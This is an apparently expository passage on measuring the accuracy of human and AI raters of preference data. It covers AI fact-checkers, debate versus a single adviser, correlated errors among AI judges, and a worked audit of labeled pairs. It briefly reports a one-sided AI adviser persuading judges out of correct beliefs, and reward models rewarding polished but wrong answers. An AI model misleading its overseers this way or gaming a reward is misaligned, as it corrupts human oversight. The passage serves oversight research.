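A developer could also give raters better tools and measure the competence of the rater and the tool together. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from chatbot answers. Careful human raters had already marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. Ordinary raters were right 75.1% of the time, their majority vote 80.6%, and an AI fact-checker with a search engine 87.7%.

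The AI fact-checker's confidence helped predict its errors. On the 280 sentences where it was least sure, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the raters could see the AI's search results and quoted evidence. This 2-point overall gain amounts to about 14 points on the 280 sentences that people judged.

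Raters who also saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence relied on the AI too much. As raters gained practice, even the evidence alone stopped helping, and the most directive assistance made them less accurate. An estimate of raters' competence with AI assistance can therefore become outdated within a single project.

AI-written critiques have had mixed results. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 study of CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find faults in answers. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

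In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Irving and co-authors proposed this in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser, who argues for one answer that may be wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested both on claims about COVID-19, with judges who held either mainstream or skeptical views. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used little-known developments in science and technology, and chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic.

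| Study | Help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Same, mainstream judges whose adviser disagreed with them | Single adviser | 65.5% | 52.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

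The third row is the most worrying for preference data. People who mostly held correct beliefs gave up many of them after hearing one side of the argument, and a rater who reads a persuasive wrong answer is in a similar position.

The gain from debate in the 2026 study is weaker evidence than it appears. The percentages imply about 92 judges, so the final accuracy of 57.6% has a margin of error of 10 points and could be no better than chance. The judges also started well below 50%, so debate would have raised their accuracy even if it only made them doubt their beliefs and guess. More encouragingly, judges who reported a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges in that analysis.

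AI judges benefited less from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%.

### Nine judges, two votes

Agreement among AI judges is not a reliable standard of correctness because their errors are not independent. Models are trained on much of the same text and fine-tuned in similar ways. A developer could cheaply add nine AI judges to every pair, but if a false belief is common in the training text, nine models that repeat it provide little more evidence than one.

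Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the problem with nine models from seven families. The main test had 1,000 items, each asking whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority vote of 100 people. Kohli calculated the correlation between each pair of judges' errors and converted the average, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

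n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. A majority of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Dawid-Skene did slightly worse than the majority vote, at 70.7%, as expected of a method that treats shared errors as evidence.

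Some of those errors may be mistakes in the answer key. On 51 items, all nine models disagreed with the human majority, and we can't tell from the votes which side was wrong. But Kohli also tested the panel on a set of preference pairs whose answers don't come from a vote, and the effective number was again about 2. The panel's majority was right on 92.7% of those pairs and the best single judge on 95.5%.

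Even accurate models share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that were each 91 to 93% accurate on preference pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three votes contained about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges would provide. Frontier models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company, so using several companies' models gives little protection against shared errors. Mixing strong and weak models raised the effective number of independent judges to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority was slightly less accurate than that of the three strong judges (91.5% versus 93.3%).

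Measuring these correlations requires trusted answers, which may share the judges' mistakes. Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, tries to estimate that overlap using at least two judges and two reference sets. In the model, each judge's score is the item's true quality, plus an error common to all the judges, plus individual noise. Each reference score contains the true quality and some unknown amount of the common error. Let K be the covariance between two judges, M₁ and M₂ the covariances between the judges and each reference, and P the covariance between the references. The variance of true quality is then

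(K × P − M₁ × M₂) / (K + P − M₁ − M₂).

Suppose K is 1.8, M₁ is 1.0, M₂ is 1.4 and P is 1.0. The formula gives 0.4 / 0.4 = 1. Subtracting 1 from M₁ leaves 0 and subtracting it from M₂ leaves 0.4, so only the second reference shares the judges' error.

In simulations, the formula works and avoids a mistake that methods with one trusted reference can make. When the trusted reference's errors had a correlation of 0.6 with the judges' errors, such a method estimated the other reference's correlation as zero, although the true value was 0.5.

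The formula has not yet worked on a real panel. It assumes that all judges respond equally to quality and to the common error, and both real panels failed Sunkavalli's test of this assumption. One was three people rating stories, and the other was six AI models checking answers in mathematics and science. Applying the formula to the AI models anyway gave correlations of 0.89, 0.96 and an impossible 1.03 where the true values were 0, 0.4 and 0.7. Even on a suitable panel, the formula would count as quality any error that affects all judges and references equally. If the judges and references all use rating scales such as 1 to 5, no number of reference sets can determine the correlations.

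### An audit of 20,000 pairs

Suppose a developer has 20,000 pairs of answers to programming questions. Forty raters labeled 500 pairs each, with one label per pair, so the developer can't analyze disagreements between raters on the same pair. The results below are invented to match the lay raters in the worked example, but the margins of error follow from the sample sizes.

The developer first draws 400 pairs at random from the whole dataset. Two specialists set aside the pairs in which both answers work equally well and the choice is a matter of taste. If they set aside 100, about 75% of the pairs in the dataset have a right answer, give or take 4 percentage points, and the rest of the audit covers only those pairs.

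The specialists then judge the other 300 pairs without seeing the raters' labels. They run the code where they can, and otherwise work separately before comparing their reasons. Suppose they settle 285 pairs, and the raters' labels were right on 211 of them. The labels are then 74% accurate on the settled pairs, with a margin of error of 5 points. Across all 300 pairs, the figure would be between 70% and 75%, depending on how many of the 15 unsettled pairs the raters labeled correctly.

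The same 285 pairs can show where the errors are. Someone who doesn't know the verdicts marks the more polished answer in each pair, and a panel of three AI judges votes on every pair.

| Settled pairs | Number | Labels that were right | Accuracy and margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| More polished answer is right | 228 | 205 | 90% ± 4 |
| More polished answer is wrong | 57 | 6 | 11% ± 8 |
| AI panel agrees with the label | 200 | 182 | 91% ± 4 |
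| AI panel disagrees with the label | 85 | 29 | 34% ± 10 |

The second row shows the systematic error that votes alone could not reveal. The third row shows a 9% rate of mistakes shared by raters and the AI panel. The developer can measure this rate only by adjudicating pairs on which everyone agrees, because an audit limited to disagreements would miss these mistakes.

The last two rows also help to plan the repairs. Switching to the AI panel's answer wherever it disagrees would make 238 of the 285 labels (84%) correct. Sending the disagreements to specialists would raise that to up to 267 (94%). In the full dataset, the specialists would have to adjudicate about 4,500 pairs.

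So far the audit has measured the raters as a group. The 285 pairs include only about seven from each rater, which is far too few to judge anyone. The developer therefore hides 100 of the settled pairs in every rater's later work, 50 with a misleading polished answer and 50 without. This costs 4,000 extra labels but no further adjudication. Because misleading pairs make up half of this set but only a fifth of the settled pairs, each rater's accuracy is

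0.8 × score on ordinary pairs + 0.2 × score on misleading pairs.

A lay rater who gets 45 of the 50 ordinary pairs and 5 of the 50 misleading ones right has a raw score of 50% and an estimated accuracy of 74%, with a margin of error of about 8 points. An expert who gets 95% of both kinds right is easy to tell apart from this rater. A random set of 100 pairs would estimate overall accuracy about as precisely, but it would contain only about 20 misleading pairs, and the margin for those pairs would grow from 8 points to 13.

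Because all forty raters judge the same 100 pairs, the developer can also count how often two of them are wrong together. With the same weights, two lay raters would both be wrong on 17% of pairs, an error correlation of 0.53. Five lay raters therefore give about as much information as 1.6 independent ones, and paying for more labels per pair would help little. One hundred pairs give only a rough figure, since Kohli's estimate for AI judges became stable at about 200 items.

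Finally, the developer keeps all 285 pairs out of the training data and tests the reward model on them. The 57 misleading pairs matter most, because a reward model that has only learned to prefer polished answers would do well on the other 228. When the developer collects preferences on a new model's answers, the audit needs a new random sample, since the share of misleading pairs may have changed.
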